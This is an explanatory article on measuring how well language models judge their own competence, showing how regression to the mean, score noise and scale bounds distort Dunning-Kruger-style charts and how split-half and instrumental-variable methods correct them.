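# Measuring how well language models judge their own competence, without regression artifacts

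## What it means for a model to judge its own competence

A self-assessment is a language model's estimate of its own performance, such as the chance that it will answer a question correctly or the share of a chemistry exam it will get right. Researchers ask the model for a number, or read off the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, and compare this estimate with the results. A model with a good sense of its limits could pass a task to a stronger system or a person instead of attempting it and failing. The research descends from the psychology of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, and has inherited that field's measures and some of its disputes. Its vocabulary is not yet settled, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work on language models, found no consensus on what "metacognition" means there.

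Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 coding tasks and asks, for each one, how likely the model is to succeed. The estimates average 80%. The model then attempts the tasks and solves 50. Its overconfidence, meaning the mean stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, is 30 percentage points. Bad luck is not a plausible excuse. The 50% is a score, the success rate on a finite set of tasks, and a score can miss the model's ability, the success rate expected over all tasks of the kind, which nobody observes directly. But a model with an ability of 80% would practically never solve as few as 50 tasks out of 100. (Out of ten tasks it would solve five or fewer about once in thirty tries, so the same percentages from a short test would mean much less.)

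We can't tell from these two figures whether the model knows which tasks it is likely to fail. It could have given 80% to every task, in which case its estimates carry no information about which ones it will fail. Or it could have given 100% to each of the 50 tasks it solved and 60% to each of the 50 it failed, and anyone who knew of this pattern could set a threshold at 80% and send every task the model would fail elsewhere. The model is overconfident by 30 points in both cases. We also can't tell whether the model would have lowered its estimate for a harder set of tasks, or whether a weaker model would have overestimated itself by more. The first question requires several sets of tasks, and the second requires several models.

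Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran an experiment of this form with 1,140 Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still showed some discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overconfidence fell and discrimination improved with general capability among the Claude models, but neither showed a trend among the Llama and GPT models.

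### Judgments about different things

Judging one's competence on a single question differs from judging it on a subject or a whole test, and a model can be better at one than at the other. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) compared two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, on seven multiple-choice tasks. It measured confidence as the probability each model put on its chosen option. On single questions, the larger model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.681. But its average confidence on each task ranked the seven tasks by accuracy less well than the smaller model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.607 against 0.679. With only seven tasks, one pair trading places is enough to produce that difference, so the result isn't evidence that larger models rank their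 subjects worse. It does show that a model's judgment about subjects has to be measured separately, even when it judges single questions well.

Confidence can also be in-advance, estimated before the attempt, or after-the-fact, estimated once an answer exists. Researchers at Anthropic drew this distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, with no answer yet proposed, and P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.500 (chance) before solving and 0.791 afterwards, while the gains for factual recall were modest. A worked solution gives a model much more to check than a remembered fact does. The distinction is easy to blur with models that reason at length before they reply, because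 such a model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and only then state its "advance" estimate. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero on their single-step tasks.

A judgment of competence can also be absolute (how many will I get right?) or relative (will I do better than others?). Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that in people the errors in these two judgments often run in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. For example, someone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz but gets 2. She vaguely senses that it went badly and guesses that she got 3. She knows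 almost nothing about how the other contestants did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, at 4. If they also got 2, she has overestimated her own score and wrongly placed herself below them.

The relative question is also weak for a language model because the peer group is whatever set of models the researcher chose, so a model's true percentile can move by thirty points without any change in the model. Absolute questions avoid this problem, but their wording still matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports gaps between estimated success and accuracy for a dozen models under different questions. On its standard tasks, one Llama model's estimated success was 12 points below its accuracy when the question concerned effort and 25 points above it when the question concerned confidence.

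### Average error, tracking and picking out failures

A self-assessment can be good in three ways. Its average error can be small. It can track ability, rising where the model is strong and falling where it is weak. It can also identify the particular questions that the model will fail. A hypothetical example shows that none of these guarantees another. Two models, A and B, each answer 100 questions in four subjects and have the same success rates.

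| Subject | Success rate of both models | A: mean estimate | A: estimate on questions it solves | A: estimate on questions it fails | B: estimate on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 20% | 50% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Law | 40% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Biology | 60% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| History | 80% | 50% | 60% | 10% | 100% |

Model A predicts 50% accuracy and gets 50%, so its average error is zero. Its subject estimates are all the same, which makes them useless for deciding whether to give it algebra or history. Question by question, though, its estimates perfectly separate its successes from its failures. Model B's estimates are 20 points too high in every subject, but they rank the subjects correctly, and subtracting 20 points would correct them. Within a subject, they don't distinguish one question from another. Pooling all 400 questions would still give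 model B an AUROC of 0.75, entirely because of differences between subjects.

Real systems show milder versions of the same thing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Although the two rates nearly match, only 79.0% of the individual choices were right, compared with 81.8% if the model had attempted every problem. Training with reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for each correct choice, raised the share of right choices to 87.8%.

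Psychologists use different names for these properties. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call the overall level of confidence "bias" and discrimination "sensitivity", and they warn that researchers often conflate the two. They add that the same person seems to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. Comparing strong and weak performers fairly therefore requires measuring metacognitive efficiency, which is discrimination relative to what performance on the task makes possible.

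### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

The best-known claim about self-assessment concerns such a comparison. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logical reasoning and grammar. The humour score was how closely a student's ratings of 30 jokes agreed with those of professional comedians. The first logic test had 20 items from a preparation guide for the law school admission test, and the second had ten problems in which students picked the cards that would test a rule. The grammar test had 20 items. After each test, students estimated the percentile of their general ability, with 50 meaning exactly average. On every test except humour, they also estimated the percentile of their score and the number of items they had got right.

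Kruger and Dunning then ranked the students by score, cut the ranking into quartiles, and compared each quartile's average self-estimate with its average result. These are the figures for the bottom quartile:

| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Percentile they gave their ability | Percentile they gave their score | Items they thought right | Items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
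| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | not asked | not applicable |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 of 20 | 9.6 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 of 20 | 9.2 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 of 10 | 0.3 |

In logical reasoning, the eleven students in the bottom quartile scored near the 12th percentile on average but placed their ability near the 68th. Students in the top quartile underestimated themselves. They scored at the 86th percentile on average but placed their ability at the 74th and their score at the 68th.

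As a group, the 45 students in the same study resembled model A, with almost no average error in their estimated scores and almost no correlation between their estimates and their results. On average, they thought they had 13.3 items right and had 12.9. They also put their ability at the 66th percentile on average, when the average must be the 50th. The correlations between actual performance and the various self-estimates lay between .05 and .19, none of them distinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

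Kruger and Dunning attributed the bottom quartile's errors to a "dual burden". They argued that in many domains, doing something well takes the same skill as recognising that it has been done well. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and, for the same reason, will not notice the mistake. Two further experiments tested this. Some weeks after the grammar test, students from the bottom and top quartiles came back to grade five other students' papers. The grades given by the bottom quartile correlated less with the true scores (.37 on average, against .66 for the top quartile), and these students did not lower their opinion of their own papers after seeing better ones.

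In the study with the card problems, half the students received a short lesson in the logic involved and then marked their own earlier answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quartile, students who had the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who did not. The trained students lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs slightly. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that missing skill can hide one's errors, but the task suits the argument unusually well. A group that averages 0.3 out of ten is probably applying the same wrong rule every time without realizing it, and one lesson corrects that, whereas errors on a law school test are more varied.

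### The pattern and its explanation

People use "Dunning–Kruger effect" for two things. The Dunning–Kruger pattern is the observation that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, whatever the cause. The metacognitive-deficit account is Kruger and Dunning's explanation of that pattern, that unskilled people overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to see their own errors. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) states the two separately, which is important because the pattern can arise without the deficit.

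In the logical reasoning study, the bottom quartile thought it had 14.2 items right and the top quartile thought it had 14.0, which is practically the same guess. The bottom quartile's overestimate of 4.6 items and the top quartile's underestimate of 2.9 differ almost entirely because the scores differ. If four language models scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, and each gave 70% as its estimate, as it would on any test, their errors would be +50, +30, +10 and −10 points. A chart of these errors would look like a Dunning–Kruger effect, even though all four models equally lack self-knowledge. Regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme value on one measure to be less extreme on another, makes such a chart steeper. Kruger and Dunning expected some regression in their own data and relied on the training experiment to show that it did not fully explain their results.

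Later work on people has found the pattern in a case where the deficit did not cause it. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates a long series of visual puzzles and asked for a confidence rating after each answer in the main phase. The familiar pattern appeared, but metacognitive efficiency was unrelated to performance, and poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones.

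Finding that weaker language models overestimate themselves more would establish the pattern but would not test the account. Testing it requires the kind of evidence Kruger and Dunning sought in their follow-up experiments. If the account is right, a weaker model should be worse at marking its own answers right or wrong, by more than its lower success rate already entails. It should have the same trouble with other models' answers, and training that improves its skill at the task should reduce its overestimates. The absence of the pattern would not refute the account either, because a developer could train a weak model to give low estimates for everything. The model would then stop overestimating itself without getting better at finding its mistakes.

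Kruger and Dunning also limited their account to domains where knowing how to judge a performance amounts to knowing how to produce one. They mentioned basketball coaches as an exception, because coaches can understand the game without being able to dunk. Some language model tasks meet this condition and others don't. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes much the same knowledge as writing one, but a model that can run a program's tests can discover that the program fails without being able to write a better one.

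## Why a chart of self-assessment against score misleads

### The chart drawn from random numbers

Suppose a thousand people take a test, and each then draws a number between 0 and 100 out of a hat and gives it as their own percentile. Nobody in this group has any self-knowledge, whether they scored high or low. A researcher builds Kruger and Dunning's quartile chart from these data. Every quarter rates itself at 50 on average. The bottom quarter's actual percentile averages 12.5, so it seems to overestimate itself by 37.5 points. The top quarter's averages 87.5, so it seems to underestimate itself by the same amount.

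Kruger and Dunning's charts show larger errors at the bottom than at the top. A little optimism shared by everyone is enough to produce this. If everyone draws a self-rating at random from 30 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, the average self-rating rises by 15 points, to 65, in every quarter of scorers, which increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

| Quarter, ranked by score | Average percentile | Error if self-ratings average 50 | Error if self-ratings average 65 |
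|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +37.5 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | +12.5 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | −12.5 | +2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | −37.5 | −22.5 |

The last column is close to real data. In Kruger and Dunning's logical reasoning study, participants in the bottom quartile overestimated the percentile of their scores by 50 points on average, and those in the top quartile underestimated theirs by 18.

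Similar simulations appeared soon after the effect was first reported. Magnus and Peresetsky recount that Ackerman and colleagues drew a similar chart in 2002 from two random variables with a correlation of 0.19, which is as high as any correlation between self-estimates and results in the logical reasoning study. At that correlation, even if people did not overrate themselves on average, the bottom quarter would rate itself near the 43rd percentile and the top quarter near the 57th.

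The random-data simulation in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down (2022), undermines the use of the chart as evidence for the metacognitive-deficit account. The post's conclusion that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology goes too far. People whose self-ratings were random would know nothing about their own performance, which would be a remarkable psychological fact about them, and the weak performers among them really would overestimate themselves.

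### Regression plus optimism

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, made the same case with real people. (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the original paper.) They combined regression to the mean with the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to rate themselves above average regardless of ability. Regression alone would make low and high scorers err by equal amounts in opposite directions. The better-than-average effect then adds to the overestimates at the bottom and cancels part of the underestimates at the top, as the 15 points did in the table. In their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either effect, and none of the variables they tested as mediators between skill and error explained the pattern. High scorers were also more likely than low scorers to neglect their own estimates of how others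 had done when placing themselves relative to the group.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, developed Krueger and Mueller's idea into a noise-plus-bias model, which Magnus and Peresetsky describe as a more precise formulation of it. The model assumes that people at every skill level judge their standing with similar amounts of random error and share a bias that depends on how hard the task seems. Unlike the metacognitive-deficit account, it predicts that a task that feels hard should push everyone's self-placement down. If the shared bias in the table were −15 instead of +15, the bottom quarter would be off by 22.5 points and the top quarter by 52.5, so the best performers would look like the ones without insight. Burson and colleagues found this kind of reversal on their more difficult tasks, where the best performers judged their standing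 less accurately than the worst.

### The slope that error produces

To see how much of a chart's tilt comes from error, we need to write down where the numbers come from. Take one model tested in many subjects, with one score and one self-assessment for each subject:

P = T + e

S = a + bT + u

P is the model's score in a subject, and T is its ability there. The error e is luck, which for a language model mostly means that these particular questions suited it better or worse than the subject as a whole would. S is the self-assessment, and b is how many points it rises when ability rises by one point, so b = 1 means perfect tracking and b = 0 means none. The constant a sets the general level of the estimates, and u covers everything else that affects them, such as the wording of the question. We assume that e and u average zero and are unrelated to ability and to each other. The reliability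 of the scores, r, is the variance of T divided by the variance of P.

The usual chart amounts to plotting the model's apparent error, S − P, against its score P. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

S − P = a + (b − 1)T + u − e

The slope of S − P on P is their covariance divided by the variance of P. Ability contributes (b − 1) times its variance. The luck e enters the score with a plus sign and the apparent error with a minus sign, so it contributes minus its own variance, and u contributes nothing. Ability makes up a share r of the variance of the scores and luck the remaining 1 − r, which gives

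slope = (b − 1)r − (1 − r) = br − 1

*Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and De Grip, 2017) derives an equivalent result in a different form. The researcher wants to measure the slope b − 1, which is the change in real overconfidence per point of ability, but error in the scores adds −b(1 − r) to it. This artifact is largest when self-knowledge is good. A model with b = 1 should have a slope of zero but is measured at −(1 − r), whereas a model with b = 0 has no artifact and a slope of −1 however long the test is.

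Suppose a model answers 30 questions in each subject with a mean accuracy of 0.70, and its true ability varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.08. The variance of ability is 0.08², or 0.0064. The variance due to luck is about 0.70 × 0.30 / 30, or 0.0070, so luck accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in subject scores, and reliability is 0.0064 / 0.0134, or about 0.48. Even if the model's self-assessments match its true ability in every subject, the slope of self-assessment minus score against score will be near −0.52. In subjects where it got 15 of 30 right, its true ability is about 60% on average, because scores that low are partly bad luck. An accurate self-assessment of 60% therefore looks 10 points too high. Where it got 27 of 30 right, its true ability is about 80% on average, so an accurate self-assessment looks 10 points too low.

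With 300 questions per subject, the variance due to luck falls to 0.0007, reliability rises to 0.90, and the slope shrinks to −0.10. The following table adds models whose estimates depend only weakly on their ability.

| Model | Questions per subject | b | r | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks its ability perfectly | 30 | 1 | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| Tracks its ability perfectly | 300 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
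| Tracks its ability weakly | 30 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.86 |
| Tracks its ability weakly | 300 | 0.3 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Tracks its ability weakly | unlimited | 0.3 | 1 | −0.70 |
| Gives the same estimate everywhere | any | 0 | any | −1 |

The slope alone therefore can't determine b. A model with b = 0.48 on an unlimited test would also show a slope of −0.52, the same as a model whose self-assessments are perfect but that answered only 30 questions. On the 30-question test, a flat line would indicate poor self-assessment, because it would require br = 1 and so a b of about 2.1, meaning that the model's self-assessments exaggerate the differences between its strong and weak subjects about twofold.

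The formula also helps in judging Krueger and Mueller's evidence. According to Feld and colleagues, the correlation between two administrations of Krueger and Mueller's tests was 0.17 for the difficult test and 0.56 for the easy one. These correlations estimate r, so people who tracked their ability perfectly would still have shown slopes of about −0.83 and −0.44. This supports Krueger and Mueller's view that regression can generate a very steep slope. But the low correlations also weaken their finding that the pattern disappeared once they removed regression, which they did by using one test to measure skill and another to compute the error. With such a noisy measure of skill, a real slope of −0.5 on the difficult test would come out at about −0.09, which is easy to miss.

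### Luck in the score

The tilt comes from using the same score both to rank performers and to compute their error. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, isolate the effect with an example of four people who each have an ability of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By luck, two of them score 80% and the other two score 70%. The first pair look underconfident by 5 points and the second pair overconfident by 5. The correlation between score and overconfidence is −1, even though all four people have the same ability and no bias.

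The distortion from luck depends on both the spread of ability and the number of questions. A comparison of one model's scores across subjects is vulnerable, because its abilities often lie close together and each subject may have only a few dozen questions. A comparison of many models on a large benchmark is much safer. If their abilities vary with a standard deviation of 15 points around 60% and each model answers 1,000 questions, reliability is about 0.99 and luck adds only about −0.01 to the slope, which is too little to explain a steep line.

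It also matters whether the model assesses itself before or after the test. The formula assumes that the self-assessment contains none of the luck in the score, which is reasonable if the model gives its confidence in a subject beforehand. A self-assessment made afterward may reflect that an unusual number of questions went badly. Feld and colleagues point out that people who know part of their luck and take it into account show a smaller artifact, though some remains as long as part of the luck is unknown. If the self-assessment picks up a fraction k of the luck, the slope becomes br + k(1 − r) − 1. For the perfectly tracking model with 30 questions per subject, picking up half of the luck would change the slope from −0.52 to −0.26. A researcher who compared the two slopes could easily conclude that the model judges its abilities better after the test, although it judged them perfectly both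 times.

### Self-assessments that follow ability weakly

The model with b = 0.3 and perfect reliability has a slope of −0.70 because its estimates vary too little with its ability. Its estimate is only 12 points higher in a subject where its ability is 90% than in one where it is 50%. The slope is not a sampling artifact, and testing the model on more questions would confirm the result. Anyone who used its estimates to decide which subjects to give it would be relying on differences much smaller than the real ones.

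Juslin and colleagues make the same distinction between regression caused by measurement error and regression that would remain with perfect measurement. They regard the latter as the more genuine effect, but still doubt that it reveals a biased way of thinking. The same people who are overconfident on hard sets of questions are often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists had explained overconfidence by a selective search of memory for evidence that favours one's answer, and Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are supposed to start searching for evidence against their answer once a task gets easy enough.

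Self-estimates that track scores only weakly can be the best use of poor information. A model that has only vague cues about how good it is at tax law should give an estimate close to its average across subjects, because an extreme estimate would usually be wrong. It will then overestimate itself in its worst subjects and underestimate itself in its best. In *Are the unskilled really that unaware?*, Krajč and Ortmann (2008) proposed a similar explanation for people, in which the unskilled face a harder inference problem than the skilled rather than judging with a bias.

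The overestimates can still do harm. Gelman (2021), in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, accepts the statistical criticism but adds that, even if regression explains everything, it is worth knowing that people of low ability overestimate how well they will do. He is right if the pattern arises because self-assessments only weakly track ability, but if it comes from luck in the scores, the low scorers may have judged their ability correctly and scored below it.

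### The ends of the scale

Predicted grades must fall between 0 and 100. A student who nearly always scores in the high nineties therefore has more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for a very weak student. As a result, random errors in self-assessment stop averaging out near the ends of the scale. In the formula, u becomes related to ability, and a model that would otherwise have b = 1 behaves as if b were lower.

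Magnus and Peresetsky argue that this explains the whole pattern, concluding that "there is an effect, but it does not reflect human nature". They used data from 665 economics students in Moscow who, after finishing the first half of a statistics exam, predicted their grade for the whole exam. Students earned a bonus point if their prediction was within 3 points of their grade. The students were not overconfident on average, with a mean prediction of 38.6 and a mean grade of 39.8. Magnus and Peresetsky shifted each year's predictions so that their mean matched the mean grade, then fitted a censored model. In the model, each student has an unstated prediction equal to their grade plus random noise, and any prediction outside the scale moves to the nearest end. Because hardly any student would write 0 or 100, a second version moves such predictions to a random point further inside the scale.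 The curve from this version fitted the average predictions almost perfectly.

Magnus and Peresetsky got the near-perfect fit by choosing the model's parameters so that its curve would lie as close as possible to the curve of average predictions. This required noise with a standard deviation of 29.6 points, while the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13.0. When Magnus and Peresetsky instead chose the parameters that made the individual predictions most probable, they got noise of 12.7 points, and the model's curve then followed the data at low grades but not at high ones, where there were few students. By the formulas in the appendix to their discussion paper, the bounds of the scale lower the expected prediction of a student with a grade of 80 by about 11 points under the first set of parameters and by about 2 under the second. With noise of a realistic size, the bounds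 therefore explain rather little about the prediction of a student at 80.

Even a perfect fit would not rule out a psychological explanation, because parts of the model are themselves psychological. The size of the noise measures how poorly students know their own performance. The random bounds also describe behaviour. In the version with realistic noise, a student whose unstated prediction exceeds 100 writes down about 75 on average. The model also assumes that unstated predictions rise one for one with grades (b = 1). If students tracked their performance only weakly, the model could represent this only as extra noise or wider bounds, so we would expect a very large noise estimate. A better test would also let b vary and check how much the bounds still explain.

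Juslin and colleagues came closer to measuring the separate contributions. They studied the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is the Dunning–Kruger pattern across question sets instead of people, so it is the closest human counterpart to a chart of one model's self-assessment against its score in different subjects. The questions had two possible answers, and confidence ran from 50% to 100%. In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, with questions sampled at random from a defined domain, the slope of overconfidence on accuracy was −0.63.

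From almost 40,000 responses, Juslin and colleagues estimated how noisily people used the confidence scale, and calculated that the ends of the scale alone would produce a slope of −0.22. Correcting for this left a slope of −0.41. Correcting only for luck in the score, by measuring accuracy on some questions and overconfidence on others, left −0.42. With both corrections the slope was −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.07. The ends of the scale and luck each accounted for about a third of the original slope, and the remainder could reflect weak tracking or nothing at all. Juslin and colleagues warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when the corrections are combined.

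The bounds for language models depend on how the researcher measures confidence. If confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen option on a four-option question, it cannot fall below 25%, so a model that does no better than guessing in a subject cannot be underconfident there. A model that gets 97% right on an easy benchmark can overestimate its score by at most 3 percentage points.

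### Sorting by score and sorting by confidence

So far the ranking has always been by score. One can equally well group the cases by confidence, and the verdict may then reverse. Take again the model with b = 1 and 30 questions per subject, and let its estimates contain some random error of their own, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Its average estimate and its average score are both 70%. These are the results to expect from one and the same set of data:

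| Subjects the researcher selects | Average estimate | Average score | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a score of 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 points too high |
| Those with a score of 90% | 80% | 90% | 10 points too low |
| Those with an estimate of 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points too low |
| Those with an estimate of 90% | 90% | 80% | 10 points too high |

Sorting subjects by score makes the model look underconfident in its best subjects, while sorting the same data by confidence makes it look overconfident in the subjects it rates highest. Both results can appear without any arithmetical mistake. Subjects with a score of 90% are mostly strong subjects in which the model was also lucky, and its estimates tend to be lower because they don't include that luck. When the model's estimate is 90%, the subject is usually strong, but the estimate also happened to err upwards, so the score tends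 to be lower. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2015), a blog post on the problem, explains that the highest levels of confidence are usually due partly to error.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) resolved a contradiction between two bodies of research. Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions had sorted by the objective probability and found that people's estimates were too cautious. Others, who studied calibration, had sorted by the stated probability and found that people were overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both with a model in which people form true judgments but random error changes the probabilities they state.

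Calibration curves for language models group answers by the confidence the model gave, say 80 to 90%, and plot the share in each group that were right. Luck in the score averages out within each group, so it doesn't tilt the curve, though it makes the line more ragged when there are few answers. Random error in the model's confidence does tilt the curve, and this matters to anyone who has only the estimates to go on, even if the tilt could be called an artifact. If answers given 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, they will be wrong one time in five instead of one in ten, whether the cause is systematic bias or noise. Gelman accordingly recommends evaluating predictions by plotting actual results against predicted ones, not the reverse.

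A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still produce a steep Dunning–Kruger chart. Suppose its cues account for only half of the variance in its ability between subjects, and it makes the best possible use of them. Its estimates then have b = 0.5. In subjects where it estimates 80%, it scores 80% on average, so its calibration curve shows no error. Sorted by score, with 30 questions per subject, the same estimates have a slope of about −0.76, and the model seems to overestimate itself by 15 points in subjects where it scored 50%. The model in the table, by contrast, would have a slope of zero on a long enough test, but its estimates of 90% would still be 10 points too high.

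Data from people show how much it can matter whether results are sorted by accuracy or by confidence. Juslin and colleagues gathered results from 130 sets of two-option general knowledge questions. When the sets were sorted by accuracy, overconfidence fell steeply as sets became easier, with a slope of −0.72 for sets the experimenters had picked and −0.53 for sets sampled at random from a defined domain, such as all the countries of the world. When the sets were sorted by mean confidence, the slope did not differ reliably from zero for either group.

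Mean confidence was 73% for both groups of questions, but people got 72% of the randomly sampled questions right and only 64% of the picked ones. Juslin and colleagues attribute this to test writers favouring surprising facts and questions on which a normally sound inference fails. The problem would be worse in a benchmark whose makers keep the questions that current models get wrong. Models would look more overconfident on it than on a random sample of questions from the subject, and sorting by confidence would not remove the difference.

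## Measuring ability separately from the error in self-assessment

### Two scores in place of one

Double-dipping makes the same luck count twice, once in the ranking and once in the error. A second score with luck of its own breaks this link. To get one, a researcher can split the questions in each subject at random into two halves and score each half separately:

P1 = T + e1

P2 = T + e2

Ability T is the same in both halves, but e1 and e2 are unrelated because the halves share no questions. The self-assessment is still S = a + bT + u, and the researcher still wants to estimate b − 1, the change in real overconfidence per point of ability.

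In the following example, a model with b = 0.5 assesses itself in four subjects before the test. We include a column for ability, which no researcher could see, so that we can check the answers.

| Subject | Ability T | First half P1 | Second half P2 | Self-assessment S | Error S − P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Law | 60 | 50 | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Biology | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
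| History | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 | +10 |

Self-assessment rises by 10 points when ability rises by 20, so the correct slope of the error against ability is −0.5. A researcher who uses P1 both to measure ability and to compute the error regresses S − P1 on P1. Their covariance is −150 and the variance of P1 is 200, which gives a slope of −0.75.

Krueger and Mueller's remedy was to rank people on one test and compute their errors from another. Here the covariance of S − P1 with P2 is −50 and the variance of P2 is 200, so the slope is −0.25. This slope is now too shallow, because P2 is also a noisy measure of ability. On average this method yields (b − 1)r, where r is the reliability of one half. A nearly flat line can therefore mean that the model's self-assessments track its ability well, or that the half-test was too short to separate strong subjects from weak ones. A chart avoids the problem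 if the researcher sorts subjects into groups by P2 and then uses P1 for both the horizontal axis and the error. The luck in P1 averages out within each group, so the groups are plotted in about the right place on both axes.

Another remedy is to correct for reliability. Regressing the self-assessment on P1 gives a slope of br, which is 0.25 in the example. The correlation between the two halves, 0.5, estimates r, so b is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Feld and colleagues warn against dividing the slope of the error by the reliability instead, which would turn −0.75 into −1.5 and make a bad estimate worse. The reliability must also be that of the score used in the regression. Here 0.5 is the reliability of one half, and the reliability of the score on all the questions would be 2r/(1 + r), or 0.67.

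Economists would use P2 as an instrument, meaning a second variable that shares the ability in P1 but not its luck. The estimate is

slope = cov(S − P1, P2) / cov(P1, P2)

The luck in P1 is unrelated to anything in P2, so the numerator is (b − 1) times the variance of ability, and the denominator is the variance of ability. Their ratio is b − 1, which in the example is −50 / 100, or −0.5, the correct value. Noise in the self-assessment does not bias the result if that noise is unrelated to P2.

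The luck cancels exactly in the example but only roughly in real data, and the instrument estimate becomes erratic when the two halves barely correlate, because the denominator is then close to zero. In the earlier case of a model that answers 30 questions per subject and whose ability varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 8 points, each half has 15 questions and a reliability of only about 0.31. With 20 subjects, the correlation between the halves could come out anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.66 by chance, so the estimate could be almost anything. The researcher needs more subjects or more questions per subject.

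### Correcting human data for reliability

In 2002, Kruger and Dunning answered Krueger and Mueller by reanalyzing their original data. They agreed that unreliable tests contribute to the errors of top and bottom performers, but held that unreliability "cannot fully explain this miscalibration" (quoted in Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*).

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested the argument on a real exam in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, co-written by Dunning and Kruger. Psychology students estimated their scores out of 40 right after finishing. The bottom quarter estimated 30.4 points and scored 22.2, while the top quarter estimated 32.9 and scored 34.8. Scores on a second exam five weeks later correlated .50 with scores on the first, and Ehrlinger and colleagues used this as the reliability. To correct for measurement error, they regressed the students'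 estimates on their scores and divided the slope by .50. (Feld and colleagues criticise them for dividing the slope of the error, which is not what the paper describes.) On the fitted line, the overestimate at the bottom fell from 8.4 points to 7.2, and the underestimate at the top from 1.7 to 0.2. Ehrlinger and colleagues concluded that the correction made little difference to the pattern.

It made more difference than the figure of 7.2 suggests. The corrected line gives that overestimate for a student whose ability is 22.2, and most students in the bottom quarter were better than that. Their average score was 6.3 points below the class average of 28.5. With a reliability of .50, their average ability was only about 3.2 points below it, near 25.3, so their estimate was about 5 points too high. By the same reasoning, the top quarter's ability was near 31.7, so its estimate was about 1 point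 too high, although the chart shows it underestimating itself. The weaker students still come out as more overconfident, but the difference between the two groups' errors shrinks from 10 points in the chart to about 4 once we allow for luck.

This calculation may allow for too much luck. The exams were five weeks apart and covered different material, so some students' mastery will have changed, and the correlation of .50 would then understate the reliability of the first exam. Replication Index raises the more basic objection that a score is an exact record of how many questions a student got right on that exam. The students in the bottom quarter really did misjudge their exam scores by 8 points. Reliability matters only when we use that result to draw conclusions about their ability.

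The correction matters less when luck has little effect on test scores. Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied a debate tournament at Cornell in which judges scored each speaker in six rounds and announced no results until the end. These scores had a reliability of .85. The weakest quarter of speakers expected an average score of 24.9 and got 23.8, on a scale where nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27. Correcting for reliability changed the fitted overestimate by only 0.1 points.

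### Exam grades with an instrument

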